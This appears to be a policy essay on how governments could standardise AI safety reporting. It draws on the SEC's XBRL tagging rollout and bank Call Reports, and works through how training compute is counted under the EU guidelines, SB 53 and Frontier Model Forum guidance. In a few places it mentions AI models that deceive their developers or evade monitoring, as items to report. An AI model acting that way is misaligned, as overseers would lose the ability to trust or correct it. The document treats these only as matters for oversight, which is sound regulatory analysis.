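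How the threshold should change over time depends on what the rule is for. If officials want to know about every model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, because such a model remains just as dangerous after a competitor releases a better one. If they want early warning of new abilities, they mainly need reports from the leading developers, and the threshold could stay where it is or even rise as budgets grow. A fixed threshold will gradually cover more models as training runs get bigger, while missing more of the kind that worried lawmakers when they wrote the rule.

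The SEC's $5 billion threshold determined only who had to start filing early, and by 2011 the rule covered nearly all companies above and below it. The compute thresholds in AI laws, by contrast, determine who has to report at all.

### Measuring capability directly

If compute is an unreliable guide to capability, the obvious alternative is to test the models. Ho and colleagues show that this is possible but would be awkward in a law. In late 2025, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 points of each other on the paper's capability scale, and the frontier was rising by about 0.55 points a year, so roughly four months of progress separated the whole group. A threshold near the top of the scale could cover one developer or several depending on small changes in the tests.

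A model can also have a specialised skill that a single score doesn't reflect. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images. A model might similarly have a modest average score but be unusually good at biology or at breaking into computers. Officials could set a separate threshold for each dangerous ability, but they would then need a trustworthy test for each one. Developers would have to run these tests on unreleased models, because a company's best model may not be public. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, notes that his charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November, the last of which scored well above Anthropic's best released model.

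Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which is how far off a model's predictions are during the stage when it learns to predict text. Lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's figures and proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on this measure. They would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A reporting rule could use the same measure as a trigger, and developers would have the figure before they finished a model.

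But Kaplan objects that the loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers and the model learns much of its skill in science and coding. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 12 points lower. A trigger based on loss would have treated GPT-4.5 as the more powerful model.

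The figures are hard to compare because the companies measure loss on different data and the index scores came from tests run in different ways. Kaplan also works for a company that such limits would bind. Still, the gaps are large enough to rule out pretraining loss as the only trigger. Anthropic proposes considering a finished model's abilities together with its capacity to escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building the next system. These would be sensible things to report, but using them as the trigger would require a company to do most of the work of reporting before it knew whether it had to report.

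Training compute is the most practical first test of who should file, mainly because developers know it early and can calculate it easily. The test would work better if the regulator could also add models that turn out to be dangerous despite using less compute, as the European Commission can.

### Whether largest first makes sense for AI

Most of the SEC's reasons for starting with the largest companies apply only weakly to frontier developers, which can afford to report and are too few to need a mass market in filing software. Later filers could learn from earlier ones only if the early reports were public, and the most useful parts might well be confidential.

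If at most 15 companies cross the threshold, dividing them into three groups would produce groups of about five. CalPERS doubted that 500 companies were enough for useful comparison. With five, an official could not tell whether an unusual figure came from an unusual company or from a badly worded question, so it would be better for all the developers above the threshold to start together.

The SEC's wish to learn and adjust does apply to AI reporting. An agency that has never collected reports on training runs will get some of its questions wrong and should expect to revise them after the first year, but it can do that as easily with 15 filers as with five. The SEC's treatment of foreign companies, which waited until there was a usable list of tags, is a better model for delay. An AI agency could likewise postpone an item until it had a workable definition, and collect the other items from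 every developer.

Smaller developers are the harder case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives rates at which compute requirements fall sixfold a year and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power every year. At those rates, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.6 million in two years. Far more companies could afford it, including some with no security team, and any of them could release a model as dangerous as one that only the leaders can build now.

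One reply is that the leaders will have had the same abilities for two years by then, so governments will have had time to prepare. Nesov argues in the LessWrong thread that if Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations and this year's better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a rival would still need 10^26 to match it. A compute threshold at that level could therefore cover the most capable models for now. But his figures are guesses, and at the rates in the table above the margin would disappear within months.

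Delay would also deprive the public of more information than it did under the SEC's rule, because an AI developer may disclose nothing until its reporting requirement begins.

It makes sense to ask less of small developers without leaving them out. The first developer to reach a new level of capability is the one most likely to discover an unexpected danger, and its report should describe its tests in detail. A company that reaches the same level two years later will have less new information about the danger. Officials mostly need to know that its model exists, how it protects the weights and what safeguards it uses, which could fit on a short form. The Japanese pilot suggests that some small developers would send even a short form late, so the agency should plan to help them and should not treat a missed deadline as proof that a company is hiding something.

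### The company or the model

The SEC applied its trigger to companies. Once a company's float had put it in a group, it had to tag the financial statements in all its periodic reports, regardless of each report's importance. AI laws have taken a mixed approach. In California, some duties apply to the whole company and others only to its models above the threshold.

Officials have good reason to make the company the main unit. Much of what they want to know concerns the company as a whole, such as how well it protects its weights, how it uses AI in its own research, and who can overrule its safety staff. Companies also change more slowly than models. A developer might release several versions of a model in a year, each just below a threshold, or train a large model and use it to produce a smaller one that is nearly as good. If the rule covers the whole company, the company gains nothing by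 dividing up its training runs. Kaplan's disclosure strengthens this argument by showing that a leading developer can advance the frontier with models that a threshold of 10^26 would miss.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in chip-hours, and publish the share that goes to each activity. In the paper's example, a company that is not holding back spends 66% of its compute on research to make models more capable, while a company that is pacing itself spends 20% on this research and 51% on serving customers. An official could tell from such figures whether a company had really slowed down, which might not be clear from a list of its training runs. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand companies determined to cheat, and propose extra auditing that they think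 could limit the error to about 6%.

The main objection is that company size is an even looser proxy for danger than training compute. A revenue or spending threshold could cover a large firm that trains only modest models for its own products and miss a small firm with a dangerous one. A developer could also avoid the threshold by moving its research into a separate firm or paying a contractor to do the training, which is presumably why California counts affiliates' revenue. And some facts only make sense for a particular model. A statement that a company's models passed its safety tests is of little use to someone deciding whether to worry about the newest one.

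This objection is persuasive against using size alone to decide who reports. It is weaker against making the company responsible for reporting, since a company can file one report that covers its security and research as a whole, with an entry for each model. The threshold for reporting could still depend on a model's compute or capabilities. A company with a model above the threshold would then report on all its significant models, including unreleased ones and those below the threshold.

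Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, fit this arrangement less well. The developer can report on the model it released but may not know what others have done to it. Someone who adds a dangerous ability with a small amount of further training might never cross a compute, revenue or spending threshold. A capability trigger could cover that person, but only if somebody tested the modified model.

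## Writing the standard list of items and limiting custom ones

After deciding who files, a rule-maker has to define each item in the filing. The SEC could skip most of this work because its final rule, *Interactive Data to Improve Financial Reporting* (2009), changed only the format and left the definitions to existing accounting standards.

AI safety reporting has no such standards. In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly asks readers to imagine accounting standards that told companies to report their true financial condition but never specified what that covers. The state AI laws come close to this. A large developer in California sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and summarises its own assessments, so two companies could both report a low risk and mean quite different things.

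By the time the SEC wanted companies to tag their financial data, accountants had been working on the definitions for about 70 years. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) traces "generally accepted accounting principles" to a proposal by an accountants' institute after the 1929 stock market crash. The institute standardised methods that businesses had developed over centuries to understand their own finances. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 required regular reports in a standard format but left the details to the accountants. Since 1973, the non-profit Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) has written the standards.

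### How the SEC got its list of tags

XBRL US, the consortium that the SEC hired in 2006, began the standard list, or taxonomy, with the items that accounting standards and SEC regulations required. It then added others that companies commonly reported. Each entry had a standard label, a definition and, where there was one, a reference to the rule behind it. The public commented on a draft, and staff from FASB and the SEC reviewed it. The taxonomy had five versions for different industries, and each company used the one that fitted its business.

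The SEC expected to update the list about once a year and to give companies notice before they had to use a new version. FASB's staff helped write tags for new accounting standards, and the SEC thought draft tags might eventually come out with the standards. FASB's parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, later took over maintaining the whole list, as The Accountant reported when the SEC adopted the 2011 version.

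This was a sensible home for it, because the people who define an item are best placed to write its tag. XBRL US's members included companies that would have to file and firms that sold software and data. That did little harm while the definitions came from elsewhere. An AI consortium asked to write a list of safety items would also be writing the definitions, and its members would have an interest in choosing ones that made them look good.

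### When a company may make its own tag

The SEC allowed custom tags only where the standard list had no appropriate tag for some reason other than its wording.

The SEC illustrated this with gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of what the company sold. Some companies call this "gross margin". The standard list had a tag for gross profit but none for gross margin. A company that used the second name had to use the gross profit tag and change its label to "gross margin" instead of creating a new tag. People reading the statement would see the company's own term, and software would treat the number like any other company's gross profit.

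The rule also required a company to create a tag when a line really differed from everything on the list, rather than use the nearest standard one. This requirement is probably more important than the limit on custom tags, because someone searching for gross profit will notice that a company is missing but may never notice that one company's figure measures something else.

Many commenters worried that custom tags would make companies harder to compare, and suggested that the SEC monitor, catalogue or discourage them. The SEC planned to use software to count custom tags. It also relied on market pressure, since anyone could see which tags were custom and ask why.

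### What companies did with the freedom

In *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* (2014), the SEC's economists examined the tagged data companies submitted between 2009 and October 2013. Among larger companies, the average share of custom tags in the main financial statements fell every year. Among smaller companies it stayed roughly flat, and by 2013 it was almost twice that of larger ones. The SEC had expected smaller companies to have the lower share, because their accounts are generally simpler.

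The economists then picked out companies whose tags were more than half custom, excluding industries such as real estate and insurance, where custom tags are always common. Smaller companies made up 96% of this group, compared with about 85% of all filers by the SEC's 2009 estimate, so a smaller company was roughly four times as likely as a larger one to be in the group. Most of the group's custom tags were in the footnotes.

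When the staff examined the tags themselves, they found that smaller companies had regularly created custom tags when standard ones were available. They found no such pattern among larger companies with high rates of custom tags, where the custom tags generally looked justified.

The most likely cause was the software. Of the smaller companies with high rates of custom tags, 64% used the same three outside providers, and one provider served 33% of all companies with high rates. The number of providers had grown from 11 in 2009 to 25 in 2011 and about 34 in 2013, and their products varied in features and ease of use. The SEC did not report how many small companies used the three providers in total, so the 64% may only reflect the providers' popularity. But the companies' own needs do not easily explain the unnecessary tags.

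This result weakens the SEC's argument that smaller companies would learn from the ones that filed first. A company that hires a contractor to do its tagging has little reason to study how earlier filers did it, and many of the contractors were new to the job.

The gap between large and small companies later disappeared, at least in the SEC's annual analyses, the latest of which is *U.S. GAAP* (2024). By 2016 the class called "smaller reporting companies" had the lowest rate of any. The average shares of custom tags for 2018 to 2020 were:

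| SEC size class | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filers | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| Accelerated filers | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| Non-accelerated filers | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Smaller reporting companies | 16% | 17% | 19% |

Compliance Week reported an average of 20% for all companies in 2014 and 19% in 2016. XBRL US (2025) gives 18% for 2023 and 17% for 2024, with the two largest size classes at 16%.

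These figures are not fully comparable. The 2014 comparison of large and small companies used the main statements in all kinds of filings, while the annual analyses use only annual reports and different size classes. Companies classify themselves, and since 2019 some have counted in two classes. SEC staff excluded text items from the analyses through 2020 and included them from 2021. A change of a point or two may therefore mean nothing, and the figures don't justify crediting better software with closing the whole gap.

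Still, about one tag in six was custom after 15 years of practice and regular updates to the list. Companies would presumably need more custom tags with a first list of AI items, because it would be written without settled definitions.

Some of those tags are useful. The larger companies with high rates often copied the definition of a similar standard tag and changed the wording to show how their own item differed, which the SEC encouraged but did not require. Readers can learn from such a tag that the company has something unusual to report and roughly what it is. A custom tag for ordinary gross margin adds no information and makes the number harder to compare across companies. The overall rate counts both kinds, so a regulator that tried to minimize it would risk losing the useful tags.

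### The bank regulators' fixed form

American bank regulators took a simpler approach and asked every bank the same questions. Banks file a quarterly "Call Report" on their condition and income with agencies that cooperate through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). The council's *Improved Business Process Through XBRL* (2006) counts about 2,600 variables for the report at the end of 2005, including some that regulators needed only for processing. Each item had a definition and a unique code, according to the FFIEC's *Data Access, Editing, and Management*.

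About 8,200 banks moved to XBRL in the same quarter of 2005. An FFIEC official said in Route Fifty's *Take it to the bank* (2006) that the switch "had to be a big bang" because the agencies could not ask banks to report twice.

Regulators used to check the reports after receiving them and contact banks about the errors. Under the new system, they published their checks as formulas that software vendors built into their products. One check was whether a bank that reported credit card income also had a corresponding asset on its balance sheet. A bank had to resolve any errors before it could send its report, and if an unusual figure was correct, it attached a written explanation.

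The SEC cited the results in support of its own rule, stating that 30% of banks' reports had fallen short of the requirements before the change and 0% did afterwards. Those percentages come from a narrower FFIEC finding that the share of data passing the arithmetic checks rose from 70% to 100%. A White House case study likewise describes the original 30% as mathematical inconsistencies. The share of data that met the wider logical requirements rose from 66% to 95%.

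A failure rate of zero is expected when software refuses to send a report that doesn't add up. The change was still a real improvement, because analysts spent less time following up on arithmetic errors and each could handle 550 to 600 banks, up from 450 to 500. But wrong numbers can still add up, so the result does not show that banks' figures became more accurate. An ordinary online form with the same checks might also have achieved much of the improvement.

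The bank regulators could use a fixed form for the Call Report because they decided what to ask. Draft taxonomies for the report shared only about 125 items with the taxonomy for banks' ordinary financial statements, according to the FFIEC. Supervisors wanted different information than investors did, so they defined their own items. An AI agency would be in much the same position, which makes the Call Report a better model than the SEC's rule for any item that every developer can report.

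Even with a fixed form, the agency would still have to write definitions. The bank regulators had Call Report data going back to 1959, so they had decades to learn which questions banks misunderstood. Fixed forms also tend to grow. One version of the Call Report grew from 51 pages in 2007 to 88 by 2025, and its instructions grew from about 440 pages to nearly 800.

### Which AI items fit in a box

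Much of what officials want to know about a frontier model could go on a form like this, if someone first settles a few awkward points about each item.

| Item | Form of the answer | What the definition has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of operations | Which operations count |
| Hardware | Chip type from a list, and quantity | Whether to include chips that were reserved but idle |
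| Start of internal use | Date | Whether an early version of the model counts |
| Safety incident | Category from a list | Where a near miss belongs |
| Internal models' share of computing | Percentage | Unit and period |
| Test for a dangerous ability | Score, with details of the test | Model version, tools and number of attempts |
| Overall judgment of risk | Prose | Which topics the argument must cover |

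Even a date can be ambiguous. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company from 24 February 2026 and was announced publicly on 7 April. A developer could enter either date under "date of deployment". Developers also constantly make small variants of their internal models, so the form would have to specify which changes make a new model.

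Percentages need even more care. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers report what percentage of the computing they use to run models internally goes to models that do sensitive work such as AI research. They propose an average over the month before publication, which fixes the period but leaves the unit open, since they would accept FLOP, hours of chip time or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Suppose a company runs two models internally that handle the same number of tokens, but the one doing sensitive work needs ten times as many operations per token. That model's share is 50% if the company counts tokens and about 91% if it counts operations. Both figures would be honest, but a chart that mixed them could not be used to compare companies.

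Test results are hard to cover with a fixed list of tags. A score depends on the instructions given to the model, the tools it can use and how the testers mark the answers, and Delaney and colleagues want companies to put all of this in a technical annex. Tests also go out of date. Charnock and colleagues recommend RE-Bench for AI research and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering, but concede that both are difficult to run reliably and may be close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too well for the test to separate them. An agency that created a tag for each test would constantly have to add and retire tags. It would do better to standardize the fields that describe any test (its name and version, the model, the date, the conditions and the score), so that new tests don't need new tags. XBRL already works this way when it records a number's unit and period separately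 from its tag.

Some items have no good definition yet. For example, Delaney and colleagues would like to know what fraction of software engineering tasks a model can complete in the company's own code, but they admit it is not obvious how to count or weight the tasks, or how much human review a task can involve and still count as the model's own work. For such items, an agency could ask for a description now and a number once there is a usable measure.

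Whether the model is safe enough to use is the most important judgment and the least suited to a box on a form. Delaney and colleagues want developers to make a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, which covers both models that misbehave on their own and employees who misuse them. For both risks, the developer would discuss means (whether the model or person could do serious harm), motive (whether they would be inclined to) and opportunity (whether they would get the chance to do so undetected). It would also set out the strongest counterarguments. A score from one to five would give the false precision that Delaney and colleagues warn against. The form could instead have a labelled section for each part of the argument, so that an official could compare what every company wrote about motive, for example.

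### Existing attempts at a standard list

Several groups have drafted lists of this sort, though none is close to being a taxonomy. The OECD runs a voluntary reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Developers answer a common set of questions, largely in prose, so their answers appear under the same headings, but readers must work out whether they mean the same thing.

The table of suggested disclosures by Charnock and colleagues is more specific, with 15 entries on the capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of models that do sensitive work inside a company. Five can be answered with numbers, such as how many employees have access. Another five could be multiple choice, such as whether a model usually works without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. The other five need prose. So about two-thirds of the list could fit on a form, but the prose items include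 how the company tested its safeguards, which an official would probably want to read first.

Delaney and colleagues offer a longer list of evidence and do not expect every report to include all of it. A company that leaves an item out should explain why it would be uninformative, since otherwise nobody can tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. A form could easily allow for this by accepting "not tested", "not applicable" or "sent separately in confidence" in place of an answer to each item, with a line for the reason, much as banks explain their odd figures. Delaney and colleagues encourage industry groups or regulators to produce standard templates once reports start coming in. Regulators seem the better choice to write the definitions, for the same reason that FASB is a better choice than a consortium of filers to maintain accounting tags.

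The proposal closest to the SEC's own system is *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Disclosures Project, a research program that O'Reilly co-directs. It would require listed companies to describe their use and oversight of AI in a new section of the annual report, with machine-readable tags on the main elements. It would also add a dedicated item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events between regular reports.

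They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025 and found that, without a dedicated item for AI, companies reported most AI-related impacts under a voluntary catch-all item. About two-thirds of the filings that they could classify were positive in tone, and safety problems rarely appeared. A catch-all item has the same weakness as a careless custom tag, because most of the information disclosed in it is hard to find.

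But their "AI incident" is an event with a meaningful effect on the business, such as an outage or a model that misprices loans. California's "critical safety incident" can be a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if no customer notices. This is the reverse of the gross margin problem, because one name covers two different things. If both lists came into use, software that matched items by name would count outages and deception together. Each list needs its own definition and code.

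The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, is more cautious. Its draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) notes that none of the leading sustainability reporting standards has a topic for AI, and offers companies prompts for using those standards without creating a new one. It warns that AI metrics are at an early stage and that many effects of AI are hard to quantify. It also advises companies to report only what is material, meaning what would influence the report's main readers. This is reasonable advice for an annual report, which has to be readable, but it would be a poor basis for a safety database. If every company decides for itself what matters, officials cannot tell whether a company left out an item because it had no problem or because it disagreed about what counts as one.

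The AI Disclosures Project set out to develop an AI equivalent of accounting principles, but it reported in *One Year Later* that "we didn't get very far initially" because there was no standard language. It has since become more interested in the logs and dashboards that companies already use to monitor their systems, which it thinks regulators could build on. Accounting standards began in roughly this way, and the approach should produce questions that companies can answer. However, a business keeps accounts because it needs to know whether it is making money. It may have no commercial reason to measure how often its model evades oversight, so someone outside the company will have to ask for items like that first.

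### Custom items with 15 filers

O'Reilly worries that regulators left to themselves will write requirements that sound plausible but don't work. This is a good argument for a short first list. An agency could start with the dates, quantities and categories it can define now, collect the rest as prose under fixed headings, and turn a heading into a set of fields once the answers show what companies can report. For the most basic items, it could borrow existing conventions. According to XBRL US's *FDIC Reporting*, American financial regulators published joint data standards in June 2026 that include a definition of a legal entity.

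The agency should still let developers add their own items. The bank form suits an industry that has done much the same things for a long time, but the most important fact about a new AI model may be something nobody thought to ask about. A form without room for that fact would give the developer an excuse to leave it out.

The SEC's limit on custom tags would also work well for training-run reports, with one addition. A developer that creates an item should have to name the closest standard item and explain the difference, as the best SEC filers did, more or less, voluntarily. The SEC had thousands of filers, so it could only count their custom tags and hope that investors would complain about the bad ones. An agency with at most 15 filers can read every custom item and call the developer about any that look unnecessary. If three developers create similar items in the same year, the agency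 will know that its standard list has a gap.

The list would then have to change more often than accountants are used to, and each change makes it harder to compare years. The bank regulators' system records which items were valid in each reporting period, and an AI agency would need the same kind of record. It should also give an item a new code whenever its meaning changes. Otherwise a chart could show a sudden jump in the number of incidents, for example, only because the definition had changed.

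## Counting the computing power of a training run

Training compute is harder to standardise on an AI form than it looks, even though the answer is a single number. Two companies could count the same run and get totals that differ by half or more without either making a mistake, because they might use different methods or disagree about which work to include.

### Two ways to count

One method works from the model's design. For each token of training data, the model makes a prediction, which engineers call the forward pass. The software then calculates how each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) contributed to the error, which is the backward pass. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter for each token:

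C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. A model with 500 billion parameters (5 × 10^11) that trains on 30 trillion tokens (3 × 10^13) needs about 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the average share of peak speed the chips achieved, which is always below 100%, partly because chips have to wait for data. Suppose the company trained this model on 30,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which have a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second in a common number format. At 40% utilisation the run would take about 39 days, and the hardware formula would also give 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

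The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both formulas and let companies use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. Companies must also document their assumptions.

A few developers already publish the calculation. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models for legal and other professional work, applies the hardware formula to each stage of training. In the first stage listed for the larger model, 128 B200 chips ran for 1,021,968 seconds (about 12 days) at 85% utilisation, which comes to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Because the inputs are published, readers can check the multiplication and see which input looks doubtful.

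### How far the methods can disagree

Utilisation is usually the uncertain input. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large training runs in *Estimation*, its guide to the database. For the 39-day run above, that range gives a total of 6.8 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A company that guessed its utilisation could therefore calculate a total above or below California's threshold.

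By that standard, 85% is very high. The *Thomson* developers estimated utilisation from measurements on a smaller model, and their figures range from 85% to 35%, the latter for one stage of reinforcement learning. If the true figure for the first stage was 50% rather than 85%, the total for that stage would be 1.5 × 10^23, about 40% lower. A single company-wide average would hide differences of this size between stages.

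Peak speed can also be hard to determine, because a chip runs faster with less precise numbers. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical model trained for a week on one chip. Its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits, and those details alone could change the estimate of computing power by a factor of four.

The design formula avoids both problems, but people can misapply it in other ways:

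- Repeated data. One model in the Commission's examples has 2.6 billion parameters and went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. A company that entered only the 61 billion would report a figure 164 times too low.
- Models that use only some of their parameters. In a "mixture of experts", each token passes through a few of the model's many sub-networks. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, entering the trillion makes the result 20 times too high.
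- The definition of an operation. Some sources treat a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, which halves the total.

The formula also leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. This is usually small, but a developer that trains on very long documents should count it separately.

Epoch AI prefers the design formula when it has enough information, because the hardware formula usually requires a guess about utilisation. A developer can measure its own utilisation, so it has less reason to avoid the hardware formula. But if the developer instead calculates utilisation by dividing the design formula's result by what the chips could have done at full speed, the two formulas will agree automatically, and their agreement is not evidence that either result is right.

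Outsiders estimate the computing power of a training run much less accurately than developers do. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction even for the models in its most reliable category, and a factor of 31 for its most speculative estimates.

### What belongs in the total

The formulas only help once a company knows which work to count. The European Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. SB 53 has one sentence on the subject. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, set out the industry's position in its May 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute.

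Later training is the least controversial item to count. The revoked federal order of 2023 did not specify whether fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) counted towards its threshold, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). The newer laws are clearer. The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and one of its recitals includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data in that total. SB 53 counts the original run plus any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to AGORA's copy of the law.

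Later training used to matter little because the initial stage made up 90% to 99% of total training compute when the EU drafted its law, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Then developers began to use much more reinforcement learning. For the Chinese model R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the initial training of the underlying model, and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. If the 500-billion-parameter model needs the same proportion of later training, that adds 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and brings its total to 1.08 × 10^26, just above California's threshold.

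A model's later training may also happen at a different company. When a developer starts from existing weights, the European Commission wants it to count the compute that produced them. SB 53 is harder to interpret because it includes the original run in a model's total but defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used or intends to use enough computing power to reach the law's threshold. A company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's very large model is therefore probably not a frontier developer.

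#### Training data that a model wrote

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. For the model phi-4, generating this text took about 25% of the compute budget for initial training, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case.

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate training data if the data are not public, including the compute for samples that the company discards. In its example, a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Generating takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. If the samples are equally long and the same model generates them and is trained on them, the company uses 200 units of compute for generation and 60 for training, so counting only the training would miss more than three-quarters of the total. Much of reinforcement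 learning is similar, because the model makes many attempts at a problem and is trained on the results.

But the Commission exempts the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. That reasoning makes sense for text a company finds on the internet, but much less for text it generated itself, since the company knows exactly how much compute it used and could lower its reported total by publishing the data. Neither SB 53 nor the Forum's guidance has a specific rule on synthetic data.

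#### A larger model as teacher

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and needed only 3% as much compute, according to Epoch AI. A report that gave only the student's compute would make the model look less capable than it is.

The European Commission nevertheless excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If five students learned from one teacher, adding its compute to each student's total would count the same run five times. The teacher may also belong to another company that keeps its compute secret. These are good reasons to leave the teacher out of the student's total, but not out of the report. The developer could name the teacher on a separate line and give its compute if known.

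The Commission also excludes the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, but it has no explicit rule on the scoring itself. The *Thomson* developers reserved 32 chips for scoring throughout each stage of reinforcement learning and listed them separately. This is sensible when the rule is unclear, because readers who would exclude scoring can subtract it.

#### Abandoned and repeated work

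Developers often start several versions of a model and keep one. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving the discarded versions out of the count because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. The European Commission similarly excludes experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that the Forum's exclusions create loopholes. The exclusion for abandoned runs is a serious problem because the company decides which runs count as abandoned. It could stop work on a large version, use that version to write or select training data for a smaller one, and then leave the large version out of the count. The Commission's wording handles this case better because the large version would have contributed directly to what the smaller one learned, although the exception for teacher models might still apply.

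Counting every failed attempt would also be misleading. If one company succeeded at its first attempt and another at its fourth, the second might report several times as much compute for an equally capable model. Its total would reflect how much compute the project used more than what the model can do. Officials might want to know both, which is another reason to report failed attempts on a separate line.

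The case for excluding recomputation is stronger. To save memory, software often deletes intermediate results during the forward pass and calculates them again when the backward pass needs them. If it repeats the whole forward pass, each token takes eight operations per parameter instead of six, and the count for the example run rises from 9 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. The extra work does not improve the model, and a company with more memory could avoid it. Both the Forum and the Commission exclude it. A company that uses the hardware formula could include it by mistake, because a measurement of how busy the chips were may cover the repeated work.

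#### The case for approximation

The Frontier Model Forum would let developers leave out small parts of the calculation if the omissions together change the total by less than 5%. It also accepts a rough hardware estimate as a first step, followed by a more precise count where the result or the threshold requires one. This is reasonable for deciding whether a law applies, because a developer whose model is at a hundredth of the threshold doesn't need a careful count to know that it falls below. Even for the run of 1.08 × 10^26, a 5% omission would leave about 1.03 × 10^26, still above the threshold. Comparing companies requires more consistency, because their figures need to mean the same thing for runs of every size.

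The European Commission allows a much wider margin of 30%. One reason it gives is that computing power is hard to estimate before training ends. An early notice needs some room for error, but a developer that has finished training knows what it did and should be able to report a narrower range.

The Forum's last recommendation concerns developers that produce many versions of one underlying model. The Forum would require a report only on the best version in each period of, say, six months, because assessing all of them would be extremely expensive. That is a fair point about safety tests, but compute figures take little work to report. The versions share most of their training, so the developer could list the shared compute once and add a line for the extra compute each version used.

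All three sets of rules count only training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing compute thresholds, found none that imposes a duty based on inference, the computing a model does when people use it. A model can often do better if it spends longer on each answer, and training compute does not measure this improvement.

### One run, three sets of rules

Suppose the company with the 500-billion-parameter model also used 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP to write private training data, 1.5 × 10^25 on a version it abandoned, and 3 × 10^25 on recomputation. It also spent 2 × 10^26 on a larger model that served as the teacher. The rules would treat the work as follows:

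| Work | FLOP | EU guidelines | SB 53 | Forum guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 9.0 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Later training | 1.8 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts, by implication |
| Private synthetic data | 0.9 × 10^25 | Counts | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Abandoned version | 1.5 × 10^25 | Excluded if only people learned from it | No specific rule | Excluded |
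| Recomputation | 3.0 × 10^25 | Excluded | No specific rule | Excluded |
| Training the teacher | 20 × 10^25 | Excluded | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Total | | 1.17 × 10^26 | 1.08 × 10^26 to 3.62 × 10^26 | 1.08 × 10^26 to 3.17 × 10^26 |

The lower end of each range is the more natural reading, and a company would presumably choose it. Removing the Forum's exclusions for abandoned and repeated work would raise its lower figure to 1.53 × 10^26. A company that forgot to count later training would report 9 × 10^25 and conclude that SB 53 did not apply to the model.

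The EU's 30% margin is wide enough to cover that mistake, because 1.17 × 10^26 is exactly 30% more than 9 × 10^25. The mistake does no harm under the EU's threshold of 10^25, because both figures exceed it. If California adopted the same margin, a company could underestimate its computing power by enough to avoid the law and still be within the permitted error.

The European rules are the most complete of the three, but they define training compute in two ways. The broad definition is for deciding whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier. For models outside that tier, the European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changes in the parameters. A figure for one of these models is therefore not comparable with a figure for a larger one unless the developer states which definition it used. The Commission expects to revise the guidelines as it gains experience.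 As of October 2026, it had not asked for formal technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

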